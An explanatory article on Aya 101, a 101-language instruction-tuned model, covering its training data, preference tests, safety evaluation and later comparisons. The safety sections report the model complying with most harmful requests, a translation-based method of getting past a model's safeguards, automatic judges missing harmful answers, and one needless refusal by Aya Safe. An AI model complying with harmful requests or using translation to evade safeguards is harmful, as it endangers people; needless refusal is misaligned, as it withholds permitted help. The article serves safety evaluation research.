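# Aya 101: Cohere For AI's instruction-tuned model for 101 languages

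## What Aya 101 is and how it was built

Aya 101 is a language model with 13 billion parameters that follows instructions in 101 languages, about half of which have little digital text. It was released in February 2024 by Cohere For AI, a nonprofit research lab that the company Cohere founded in 2022 and that is now called Cohere Labs. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including for commercial purposes. The researchers built it by further training mT5-XXL, a multilingual model that Google published in 2020, on requests paired with suitable answers. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *Aya Model* and call the model simply "Aya"; the number distinguishes it from later Aya models, which cover fewer languages.

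### The project and its purpose

The Aya project began in January 2023 in the lab's open-science community, a network of independent researchers. Its name is the Twi word for "fern", a symbol of endurance and resourcefulness. More than 3,000 people took part, according to Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance*. Üstün and colleagues say they came from 110 countries, but *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries, the number VentureBeat also reported at the launch. The contributors were volunteers, and the project asked for fluency in a language rather than a background in AI.

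The Aya team set out to remedy a shortage of data. Open models that followed instructions well, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, worked mainly in English, and their training data was mainly in English too. Üstün and colleagues report that 73% of popular instruction datasets were mainly English, citing *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of 1,858 datasets. Multilingual datasets often kept the instructions in English, and models trained on them worked best when users wrote in English. The team wanted a model that people could use in their own language, and that covered far more languages than the 25 to 52 covered by comparable open models.

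The team sorted the model's 101 languages into three classes to track how well it serves languages with different amounts of data. The classes are based on *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), which divides the world's languages into six groups, numbered 0 to 5, by the resources available for language technology. The team classed groups 4 and 5 as "higher-resourced" (English, Arabic and Hindi, for example), group 3 as "mid-resourced" (Indonesian, Kazakh), and groups 0 to 2 as "lower-resourced" (Igbo, Gujarati, Yiddish). Üstün and colleagues count 51 lower-resourced languages in their text and 53 in a table, both just over half of the total. Because the classes depend on data rather than number of speakers, Basque counts as higher-resourced and Hausa as lower-resourced, though Cohere For AI's figures give Basque about half a million speakers and Hausa about 70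 million.

### Instruction finetuning and the earlier models

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of a very large body of text. It can then complete a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on pairs of prompts and good answers. In one Malay pair from the Aya data, the prompt is a question about what nasi lemak is, and the answer describes a traditional dish of rice cooked in coconut milk. Training on enough pairs, covering enough kinds of task, also makes a model better at tasks that are not in the training data.

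Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, had already applied the method to many languages at once. They assembled xP3, a collection of tasks in 46 languages that was 39% English and used only English prompts, and finetuned two families of pretrained models on it. Finetuning mT5 produced mT0, whose largest version has 13 billion parameters, and finetuning BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, produced BLOOMZ. The Aya team mainly compared its own model with these two published models.

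mT5 and BLOOM differ in design as well as size. mT5 is an encoder-decoder model, as are mT0 and Aya 101, which are built on it. The encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder uses the result to produce the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. BLOOM is a decoder-only model, a single network that continues whatever text it receives. On tasks absent from the finetuning data, mT0 scored higher than BLOOMZ, even though BLOOMZ is more than ten times its size. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this to the encoder-decoder design, a pretraining method that suits it, and longer pretraining (1 trillion tokens for mT5 against 366 billion for BLOOM).

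mT0 and Aya 101 share a base model, but mT0's finetuning covered only 46 languages, compared with 101 for Aya 101, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of the new finetuning data. The Aya team therefore trained another baseline, mT0x, by finetuning mT5 on xP3 extended to all 101 languages, with no filtering or rebalancing. mT0x matches Aya 101 in base model, size and language coverage, so the main difference is the finetuning data.

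### Why the team chose mT5

The Aya team chose mT5 as its base model because it covered 101 languages, more than any other open generative model available at the time. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, drew the pretraining text from 71 monthly scrapes of the public web and kept every language with at least 10,000 pages. During training, they hid 15% of the tokens, in runs of three on average, and the model learned to restore them.

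A corpus of this kind has much more text in some languages than in others, so Xue and colleagues sampled each language with probability proportional to |L|^0.3, where |L| is the number of examples in language L. A language with 1,000 times as many examples as another then appears only about eight times as often. The exponent is a compromise, because a lower value would show the model the same few pages of a small language until it memorised them, while a higher one would leave small languages with almost no training.

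Languages missing from pretraining are hard to add later because the model has no useful internal representation of their words. Üstün and colleagues give this as their main reason for putting coverage first. However, Sutawika and colleagues found that BLOOMZ improved at judging whether one sentence follows from another even in Thai, which made up an estimated 0.006% of BLOOM's pretraining text. That test only requires a model to pick one of three labels, and the same researchers say a model might beat chance on it with little or no understanding of the language. An instruction-following model has to be able to write a paragraph of Thai, which is much harder.

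The team considered three alternatives to mT5 as the base model. BLOOM covered fewer languages, and mT0's lead over BLOOMZ suggested that mT5 was the better base. The newer multilingual model umT5 gave no better results in early experiments. Meta's Llama models were stronger than mT5 but centred on English.

Üstün and colleagues are open about the price of the choice:

- mT5's knowledge was several years old by the time of the release.
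- It had seen no computer code in pretraining, so the team added no code datasets from the newer public collections it drew on.
- It had learned from sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the team kept that limit in finetuning, which holds back performance on longer inputs.
- Newer English-centred models were more capable overall.

With 13 billion parameters, the result was also too large for much consumer hardware.

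The model may also have been too small. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for what happens as a model of fixed size covers more languages. At first, languages with little text benefit from similar languages with more, but past a certain point quality falls across all languages. Extra capacity eases the problem. In the 2019 experiments, a larger model trained on 30 languages matched one trained on 7, though a version trained on 100 still lagged behind. Üstün and colleagues suspect that even 13 billion parameters are far too few for 101 languages, but mT5 had no larger version.

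It is still unclear how firm this limit is. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's embedding space, the internal map on which it places words and sentences by meaning, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. Doubling the number of languages would then add a fixed amount to the required size instead of doubling it. The paper also finds that the curse still occurs in practice, to a degree that depends on data, compute and evaluation method. The proof covers the structure of representations, not the quality of written answers, so it does not settle how large Aya 101 should have been. It does make the finetuning data, the part the Aya team could control, look more important.

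### The six sources of training data

The team gathered about 203 million examples, two and a half times as many as in xP3, and reduced the English share to 21.5%.

| Source | Examples | Languages | Average answer, in characters | Share in lower-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xP3x (pruned) | 168 million | 101 | 780 | 13.6% |
| Data Provenance datasets | 1.65 million | 14 | 78 | 2.0% |
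| Aya templates | 18.9 million | 61 | 209 | 5.2% |
| Aya Dataset | 199,500 | 64 | 501 | 56.2% |
| Translated datasets | 7.5 million | 93 | 219 | 50.9% |
| ShareGPT-Command | 6.8 million | 93 | 1,080 | 50.9% |

Most of the pool comes from templates, which are fixed wordings that turn entries in existing research datasets into prompts and answers. For instance, two sentences labeled "same meaning" become a question about whether they mean the same thing, followed by "yes". One template can produce thousands of examples with almost no effort, but they all sound alike and the answers are often a word or two long.

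xP3x is the largest templated source. In full it holds 680 million examples in 277 languages, and the team cut it to the 101 languages of mT5. Then people reviewed its templates. At least two reviewers inspected each one and recommended removal if it led to very short or empty answers, if it barely differed from another template, or if it contained errors of grammar or structure. They threw out 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones. Because many of the rejected templates were small, this removed only 19.7% of the English examples and 18.3% of the multilingual ones, and the average length of the instructions rose by 7.0% and 16.8%.

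Üstün and colleagues say in one place that reviewers settled disagreements by a third reviewer's vote, and in another that they did so by discussion. More importantly, four people covered the whole collection, and they judged the non-English samples through Google Translate. This is good enough for spotting a one-word answer or a near-duplicate, but poor for noticing bad grammar in Shona or Lao, because the translation may correct errors or add its own.

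Two smaller sources added variety to the templated material. The Data Provenance datasets, 161 in number, are almost entirely in higher-resourced languages and supply different styles of task, including prompts that contain a few worked examples. The team took at most 20,000 examples from each and left out the kinds of task it meant to use for testing. For the Aya templates, the project's volunteers wrote instructions in their own languages, where xP3 had offered English instructions or translations of them. (Üstün and colleagues count 61 languages for this source in a table and 51 in their text.)

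The Aya Dataset is the only source in which people wrote or edited every pair. Contributors wrote prompts and answers, improved existing ones and rated each other's work. They produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, about two-thirds of them from scratch. Removing Wolof, which mT5 does not cover, left 199,500 pairs in 64 languages. When contributors rated samples from the various sources, they approved about 81% of the newly written pairs and about 50% of those from xP3, though the newly written pairs were the work of fellow contributors.

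Contributions were uneven across languages. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 annotators, but 12 languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one each. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one person's habits can strongly influence a language's data. They mention a contributor who submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic that were extracts of text followed by their continuations, rather than questions and answers. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

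Human writing made up about 0.1% of the pool, so the team used machine translation to add breadth. It took 19 English datasets, chosen for their varied tasks and long answers, that the Aya project had translated with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. To avoid repeating the same content in 93 languages, the team drew a different random sample of up to 3,000 examples from each dataset for each language. The exception was Dolly, a set of 15,000 open-ended requests and answers written by Databricks employees, which the team used in full.

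Most of the lower-resourced languages had few open-ended examples apart from translated ones, and translation quality varied greatly. NLLB's translations from English had a mean score of 48.2 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, and scores ranged from 10.9 to 69.6 across languages. Üstün and colleagues also noticed "translationese", the stilted phrasing typical of translated text, and say its effect on instruction following is not well understood.

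### Licences and the ShareGPT-Command data

Because the team planned to release the model under Apache 2.0, it used the Data Provenance Initiative's tools to select public datasets whose creators reported a licence that permits commercial use. This favoured data from academic research, which makes up a disproportionate share of freely licensed multilingual data and tends to have short answers. That was one reason the team pruned the data and added longer material from elsewhere.

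ShareGPT-Command was the main source of such material. ShareGPT is a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so its prompts came from real users. Because ChatGPT's terms of service prohibit training other models on its answers, the team kept only the prompts and had Command, Cohere's commercial model, write new answers in English. Cohere's terms contain the same prohibition, but the company granted the project an exception. After removing prompts that contained web links, exceeded 10,000 characters or included languages other than English, the team had 61,872 pairs, which it translated with NLLB into 93 languages to produce 6.8 million examples. The answers are the longest of any source, and all are machine-written and, in every language but English, machine-translated.

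The licence filter left in some datasets that are not clearly licensed for commercial use. The xP3x datasets with templates that survived the review include XL-Sum, a collection of news summaries, and SciQ, a set of science questions. Üstün and colleagues list both under licences that bar commercial use, and they mark the licences of several others as unknown. Apache 2.0 therefore covers the model itself, and a company that needs all the training text to be licensed for commercial use could not rely on it.

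### The training run

The team finetuned the model for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 256. They packed several short examples into one sequence, so a batch held about 850 examples on average, or roughly 25 million over the whole run. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* lists the hardware as a TPUv4-128, a cluster of Google's specialised AI chips. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, was 0.0003. Google's researchers had used 0.001 when finetuning mT5, but the Aya team got better results with the smaller value, possibly because its data was so varied.

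Each training step averaged the model's error over the tokens in each answer, then averaged those results across answers. This gave a one-word label the same weight as a 500-word essay and kept long answers from dominating.

Training used 25 million examples, about an eighth of the pool, so it mattered a lot how often the team drew from each source. The team compared three sets of sampling weights and chose the one that favoured translated data. It kept the model from the last training step and did no preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Aya Safe, a variant trained to refuse harmful requests, came from a separate run of the same length.

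## How people and GPT-4 judged its answers, and how safe they were

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure how well a model writes, so Üstün and colleagues asked people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to choose between Aya 101's answers and those of other models. Both preferred Aya 101 by a wide margin. The team also tested how the model responded to harmful requests and found that it usually complied.

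### The preference tests

The main test used 200 open-ended Dolly prompts that the team had kept out of the training data. Reviewers had picked prompts that did not depend on a particular culture or place. NLLB translated them, and people corrected the translations in six languages.

Professional annotators, paid 30 Canadian dollars an hour, compared answers in seven languages. For each prompt, they saw two answers in random order and chose the better one. They considered first whether each answer did what the prompt asked, then its grammar, sense and creativity. Ties were allowed but discouraged. Each pair had one judge. GPT-4 also compared answers under similar rules, in the same seven languages and in Chinese, Turkish and Telugu.

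A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. People preferred Aya 101 to mT0 and to mT0x about 77% of the time on average. GPT-4 preferred it to mT0 87% of the time and to mT0x 86% of the time. The table shows Aya 101's win rates in the languages that both people and GPT-4 judged. Russian and Serbian have no mT0 figures because mT0's finetuning did not cover them.

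| Language | Against mT0: people | Against mT0: GPT-4 | Against mT0x: people | Against mT0x: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 78.5% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| English | 77.5% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| French | 91.0% | 86.5% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| Hindi | 66.0% | 87.4% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| Russian | – | – | 66.0% | 89.0% |
| Serbian | – | – | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| Spanish | 71.0% | 89.5% | 87.0% | 85.5% |

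Üstün and colleagues give slightly different averages elsewhere. They report 75% for people's judgements against mT0x, and 80% for people's judgements and 89% for GPT-4's against mT0. The results by language support 77% for people's judgements in both comparisons.

The team also compared Aya 101 with Bactrian-X, a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA finetuned on machine-translated instructions in 52 languages. Because Bactrian-X had already been trained on the Dolly prompts, the team switched to prompts that fluent speakers had written for the Aya Dataset, 250 in each of five languages. GPT-4, the only judge, preferred Bactrian-X's answers 60% of the time in English and Aya 101's an average of 82% of the time in Arabic, Chinese, Telugu and Turkish, which fits LLaMA's focus on English.

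None of these tests included BLOOMZ. The human comparisons that Üstün and colleagues report, including those in the appendices, involve only mT0, mT0x and Aya Safe, so they do not show whether people prefer Aya 101's answers to BLOOMZ's. However, Cohere Labs states on the model card that Aya outperforms mT0 and BLOOMZ in a wide variety of "automatic and human evaluations", which implies that people compared Aya 101 with both.

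The preference tests mostly covered languages that the team classifies as higher-resourced, including all seven that people judged and all but Telugu of the ten that GPT-4 judged. The team had 250 prompts in Yoruba but did not use them because OpenAI had not reported how well GPT-4 handles the language. The tests therefore provide very little evidence about the lower-resourced half of Aya 101's languages, which most needed a new model.

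### Why a one-point benchmark lead became a large preference lead

On held-out tasks, meaning kinds of task kept out of its training data, Aya 101's average accuracy was only one point higher than mT0's (73.9% against 72.9%). Each task offers a few possible answers, and the model's choice is the one it assigns the highest probability, so it never has to write a sentence. mT0 is good at such tasks, and Üstün and colleagues point out that much of mT0's finetuning data came from classification tasks, where the right answer is often a word or two.

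They blame the same data for mT0's short answers to prompts that call for longer ones. On the Dolly prompts, its answers averaged 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya 101. One prompt asked what to look for when buying a new motorcycle. mT0 answered "a motorcycle that meets your needs" in English, just "four" in Hindi, and, when prompted in Arabic, gave a list of parts in English. Aya 101's English answer listed brand, model year, mileage, price, warranty and reliability. Aya 101's high win rate is therefore due as much to mT0's weakness at open-ended requests as to its own strength.

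Bactrian-X averaged 47.3% on the held-out tasks, almost 27 points below Aya 101, but GPT-4 preferred its English answers to Aya 101's. This is another sign that picking answers and writing them are different skills, although the 47.3% is an average over many languages and may understate the model's English ability.

### Whether length swayed the judges

Judges can favour a longer answer even when it is no better, and Üstün and colleagues assume that this affected GPT-4 to some extent. The results by language support this assumption. GPT-4 preferred Aya 101 to mT0x 85% to 90% of the time in every language tested, while people preferred it 66% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. In Russian, where annotators complained about Aya 101's grammar, people preferred it 66% of the time and GPT-4 89%.

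Human and GPT-4 judgments differed clearly on numbered lists. Aya 101 tended to put a stray phrase before each item, such as "The time" and "What to do?" in its Spanish advice on motorcycles. For that prompt, the annotator preferred mT0's short answer, while GPT-4 preferred Aya 101's. The team found that GPT-4 generally did not seem to penalize such lists.

Most of the gap between people and GPT-4 comes from ties, however. People called a tie on 15% of prompts, often because both answers were bad, while GPT-4 did so on 3%. People preferred the other model's answer on about 8% of prompts, and GPT-4 did on about 10%. So GPT-4 mostly gave Aya 101 extra wins where people thought both answers were bad. A preference for longer answers would produce this pattern, but so would a reluctance to call ties.

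GPT-4's agreement with people is less reassuring than it looks, because two judges who both favour the same model will often agree by chance. At the win and tie rates above, chance alone would produce agreement about 68% of the time. Üstün and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.3% of comparisons with mT0 and 70.4% of those with mT0x, though their results by language average about 76% and 77%. They compare this with the 65% to 77% agreement between pairs of people.

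A fairer comparison uses the samples of 100 prompts that a second person also rated. In the three samples comparing Aya 101 with mT0 or mT0x, people agreed with each other 70% of the time on average, and with GPT-4 63% of the time. When the choice was harder, between Aya 101 and Aya Safe, GPT-4's agreement with people over the full set of prompts ranged from 39% to 64%.

People may also have favoured longer answers, but the team did not test for this by comparing answers of similar length. The annotators gave other reasons for their choices, saying that Aya 101's answers were more complete and less nonsensical, even when imperfect, and that mT0 and mT0x sometimes replied in the wrong language. The second ratings also put Aya 101 ahead, at 83% in Spanish (originally 71%), 58% in French (originally 72%) and 79% in Russian (originally 66%). Its lead therefore looks solid, though the exact percentage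 for any one language looks unreliable.

A win rate also measures only how one model compares with another. The same annotators reported that Aya 101 repeated itself, got stuck in loops, drifted off the subject, contradicted itself and got facts wrong. Its grammar was worst in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the machine-translated training data caused many of these faults, partly because such errors are systematic within a language.

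### Harmful requests and Aya Safe

The team did not specifically train Aya 101 to refuse harmful requests. They tested it with 120 requests per language from a translated version of AdvBench, a collection of requests for help with harmful acts. An answer counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the user's aim or offered at least one step towards it, whether or not the step would work. Annotators judged 89–90% of Aya 101's answers harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi.

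GPT-4 judged answers in 11 languages. In the three that people also judged, its rates of harmful answers were 7 or 8 points lower than theirs. Its lowest rates for Aya 101 were 65% in Zulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic. Üstün and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the model's weaker command of those languages, which makes its harmful advice less usable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) describes the same problem in safety testing generally, where basic grammatical failure can distort the results of tests that rely on free-form answers.

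Aya Safe was the team's attempt at a remedy. It used safety context distillation, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests as if it had received a safety instruction, without needing one each time. Earlier work had applied the method in English, and Üstün and colleagues believe they were the first to extend it to many languages. It worked as follows:

1. The team wrote an instruction that asked whether a request was harmful and, if so, told the model to explain that it would not help. NLLB translated the instruction into each language.
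2. The team collected 1,360 harmful requests per language from AdvBench and a similar collection called XSafety, again using NLLB where no translation existed.
3. An early version of Aya received each request together with the instruction and wrote a response, usually a refusal. The team discarded about 3% of the responses because they were too short, too long or too repetitive.
4. The team paired the remaining responses with the original requests, without the instruction, and added them to the finetuning data with a sampling weight of 3%. Finetuning on this mixture produced Aya Safe.

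The early Aya could already refuse requests in many languages when instructed to. Its refusals often included a statement that Cohere had trained it, so the team concluded that it had learned to refuse from Command's answers in the ShareGPT-Command data. But leaving such an instruction in place permanently can make a model refuse harmless requests, and in early experiments this one made toxic text about racial and gender groups about 19% more likely.

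GPT-4's ratings show how the share of harmful answers changed:

| Language | Aya 101 | Early Aya with instruction | Aya Safe, 0.5% weight | Aya Safe, 3% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Arabic | 82% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Hindi | 82% | 23% | 10% | 13% |
| Zulu | 65% | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 71% | 28% | 31% | 10% |
| Average of 11 languages | 82% | 12% | 11% | 5% |

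People rated 4% to 11% of the final Aya Safe model's answers as harmful across English, Arabic and Hindi, with the highest rate in Hindi. Giving the safety data the smaller weight was nearly enough in English but left a quarter or more of the answers harmful in Zulu and Gaelic. The amount of safety data therefore has to be set for the languages where it helps least, and any side effects affect every language.

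GPT-4 and people agreed on 93% of these harm ratings, but partly because nearly all of Aya Safe's answers were harmless. In English and Arabic, GPT-4 missed most of the few answers that people considered harmful. Its harm rates for languages that nobody checked, such as 3% in Zulu, may therefore be too low. The test was also fairly easy, because the AdvBench requests came from the same collection as some of the training requests, and the team left out sophisticated attempts to get around a model's refusals.

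Safety training lowered Aya Safe's scores on benchmarks of general ability by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The team suspects the drop came from added refusals that were too repetitive and narrow in subject. On the Dolly prompts, people preferred plain Aya 101 in 36% of comparisons and Aya Safe in 28%, and called the other 36% ties. GPT-4 again called fewer ties, and preferred Aya 101 by 50% to 38%. The researchers looked for needless refusals in Aya Safe's English and Turkish answers and found one arguable case, in which it declined to give harmless financial advice. Ordinary requests seldom provoke refusals, though, so harmless questions that sound dangerous would have been a better test.

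### The version people can download

The public model appears to be plain Aya 101, with no safety training. Üstün and colleagues name the version whose sampling weights favoured translated data as their final model and treat Aya Safe as a separate one. Cohere Labs' model card lists the five groups of training data, which do not include the refusals. The file history of Cohere For AI's *aya-101*, the model's repository on the hosting site Hugging Face, records the original upload simply as the "Aya checkpoint". There is no sign that the lab released Aya Safe.

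A user could easily miss that the public weights are not Aya Safe. The model card refers readers to the paper for the team's "effort at safety mitigation", but doesn't mention that this work produced a different model. Hugging Face also labels some files in the repository "Safe", but the label comes from a file scan and is unrelated to Aya Safe. Anyone who builds a product on the public weights should assume the model will answer most harmful requests, and should add their own safeguards.

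### Toxicity and gender bias

The team also measured how often Aya 101 produces toxic text when nobody asks for it. They gave the model the openings of about 10,000 inoffensive sentences in 14 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. Aya 101 was less toxic than mT0x in every language. On average, a prompt had an 8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation among the 25. The figure was the same for Aya Safe, so learning to refuse harmful requests did not make its ordinary text less toxic.

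When given prompts about gender, ethnic and religious groups, Aya 101 produced less toxic text than mT0x in six languages but more toxic text in English, particularly about Asian people, White men and Indian men. Its continuations often included words such as "evil" and "stupid" for White men, and "destitute" and "useless" for Indian men.

To test for gender bias, the team had the models translate English sentences about people in various occupations into eight languages that mark gender. Aya 101 chose the right gender 51.8% of the time and mT0x 49.5%. All the models leaned towards male forms, but the gap in performance between male and female forms was smaller for Aya 101 (20.2 points) than for mT0x (24.1). Aya 101 relied more on stereotypes, though, and its accuracy fell by 22.3 points when a sentence went against one, compared with 19.4 for mT0x.

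Üstün and colleagues urge caution about these results. Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable English text, and its scores change over time. The tests cover almost no lower-resourced languages. Most of the prompts are machine translations from English, so they may not resemble what speakers of other languages write. The team likewise says that the requests used to train and test Aya Safe reflect an "Anglo-centric view of harmfulness".

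### Safety across languages since Aya

Aya 101 was unusual because it was about equally unsafe in English, Arabic and Hindi. Other studies of the time found that models were much safer in English than in other languages, because developers had concentrated their safety training on English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the best-known result, from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

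The gap is smaller in at least one later model, but still there. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. A machine labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

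Automatic judges have also remained a weak point. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave exactly the same harm rating on a five-point scale as a native speaker for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The researchers had no human check for lower-resourced languages, so they compared ratings of the original answers with ratings of English translations. These matched 72% to 95% of the time.

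Translation can extend safety work to more languages, as it did for Aya Safe, and developers still rely on it heavily. Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model that screens for harmful content, covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the data for such tools relies substantially on machine-translated English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a method for adapting harmful requests to local cultures in 60 languages, and the adapted requests exposed failures in leading open models that direct translations did not. Aya Safe's low rates in Arabic and Hindi were measured only on translated requests, so they may understate the harms that speakers of those languages would encounter.

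Local detail may not be the main obstacle, however. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of translated and culturally adapted harmful requests were similar within the same language, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that safety training had established in English. The evidence is correlational, but it favours training on refusals in each language, as the Aya team did, over relying on English safety training to transfer.

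## Reception, the ACL award and tests by others

Press coverage of the launch on 13 February 2024 was favourable, and nearly all the figures in it came from Cohere For AI. VentureBeat repeated the lab's statement that Aya beat mT0 and BLOOMZ on benchmarks "by a wide margin", but its lead over mT0 on held-out tasks was one point. SiliconANGLE, in *Cohere for AI unveils Aya, a multilingual open-source AI with 101 languages* (2024), reported a score of 75% in human evaluations against "leading open-source models", but mT0 was the only model in those evaluations from outside the project.

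In *Aya* (2024), a blog note from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison focused more on the data. He quoted the project's description of 513 million examples made by "templating and translating existing datasets" and took it to mean that most of the data was automatically generated. He was right, since the 513 million examples are the full collection released alongside the model, and people wrote or edited only 204,000 of them, about 0.04%.

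In Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field*, Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, was more guarded than much of the coverage, calling Aya "a massive leap forward" but also a "bandaid" for a wider problem. Researchers still did not know why language models adapt so badly to languages missing from their pretraining, or how best to evaluate models that people expect to do everything. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had built a model for Serbian and closely related languages, told VentureBeat that projects like Aya were crucial but "definitely not enough". Gordic wanted large, high-quality datasets for each language, with government support.

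### The ACL award

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society for language technology research, gave a Best Paper Award to Üstün and colleagues' paper on the model at its annual meeting in Bangkok in August 2024. *Aya Dataset*, the companion paper on the data, did not share the award. Cohere For AI (2024) congratulated the authors and the project's collaborators in its newsletter.

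At least one other paper won the same title that year. The research group ChangeLing Lab announced a Best Paper Award for a study on reconstructing ancestral languages. It won in a category for "non-publicized" papers, but ACL policy gives winners in both categories the same title. The Allen School's *A way with words and trillions of tokens* also lists separate prizes for the best theme, resource and social impact papers. Neither the Aya paper's entry in ACL's online archive nor the lab's newsletter gives the judges' reasons, so the award shows that they thought well of the paper but doesn't support any particular result.

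### Aya 23 and the turn from breadth to depth

By the time of the award, the lab had already replaced Aya 101 for the most widely used languages. In May 2024, it released Aya 23, which covers 23 languages and has versions with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both were finetuned from pretrained models in Cohere's Command series. In *Aya 23*, Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) called mT5 "relatively outdated" and described the new models as an experiment in "depth vs breadth". They hoped to ease the curse of multilinguality by giving more capacity to fewer languages.

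They compared the models on languages that Aya 23 covers, except on the held-out tasks, where they used every language available:

| Test | Aya 101 (13B) | Aya 23 (8B) | Aya 23 (35B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks, accuracy | 62.1% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Exam-style knowledge questions, 14 languages | 41.1% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| School mathematics, 7 languages | 8.1% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| Translation into English, spBLEU | 35.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
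| Translation from English, spBLEU | 30.4 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 27.5 | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests, 6 languages | 84.0% | 51.9% | 26.2% |

(spBLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a reference text, and higher is better.)

Aya 101 matched the smaller Aya 23 model on summaries but was far behind in mathematics. Human annotators also preferred the newer models, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did. In five languages, annotators chose the 8B model's answers 50.8% of the time and Aya 101's 35.6% of the time, and called the rest ties. In English, Aya 101 was ahead, 44% to 43%. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model 82.4% of the time across ten languages. The annotators saw answers from unfinished versions of Aya 23, which may explain part of the difference. However, GPT-4 had also given the favoured model a larger lead than people did in the original Aya 101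 tests.

Aryabumi and colleagues credit both Aya 23's stronger base model and its smaller number of languages, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects because both changed at once. Aya 23 also differs in being decoder-only and in being finetuned on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Aya 101. Cohere's Command R+ generated its machine-written training answers directly in each language, whereas Aya 101's were translated from English. To measure the effect of the number of languages alone, researchers would have to finetune the same base model on 23 languages and on 101.

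The results also raise doubts about Aya 101's original benchmark scores. The model averaged 73.9% on held-out tasks in its own paper but 62.1% in the new tests, because Aryabumi and colleagues left out one task and used different prompts. The 13-billion-parameter Bactrian-X trailed Aya 101 by almost 27 points in the original tests, but a 7-billion-parameter version finished slightly ahead in the new ones, at 62.7%. If the choice of tasks and prompts can change scores this much, Aya 101's one-point lead over mT0 is weak evidence that it was better at such tasks. Aryabumi and colleagues did not retest mT0, saying that Aya 101 had already "significantly outperformed" it.

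Aya 23 favors depth over coverage. It leaves out Hausa, Burmese and Yoruba, among others, so it could not replace Aya 101 for speakers of those languages. The Aya project classifies 18 of the 23 languages as higher-resourced, five as mid-resourced and none as lower-resourced. Aryabumi and colleagues estimate that the 23 languages serve about half the world's population, and acknowledge that the selection underrepresents the languages of Asia and Africa.

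### African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is one of the broadest outside tests of Aya 101 in such languages. The revised version, which includes models from 2024, covers 15 tasks, 22 datasets and 64 African languages. It compares ten open models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model wrote out its answers. The researchers tried three to five prompts per task and reported each model's best result, so that an unlucky wording would not lower its score.

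Aya 101 came fourth among the open models. The table shows some of its scores beside those of the two best open models and GPT-4o:

| Task | Aya 101 (13B) | Gemma 2 (27B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 70.3 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 74.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 51.5 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 64.3 |
| Finding answers in an English or French text | 62.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 43.4 |
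| Reading comprehension | 60.7 | 53.9 | 49.7 | 69.2 |
| Exam-style knowledge questions | 30.9 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 60.4 |
| School mathematics | 4.4 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 49.8 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.0 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Picking out names | 0.0 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 40.7 |
| Average of all tasks | 40.1 | 47.7 | 43.3 | 59.6 |

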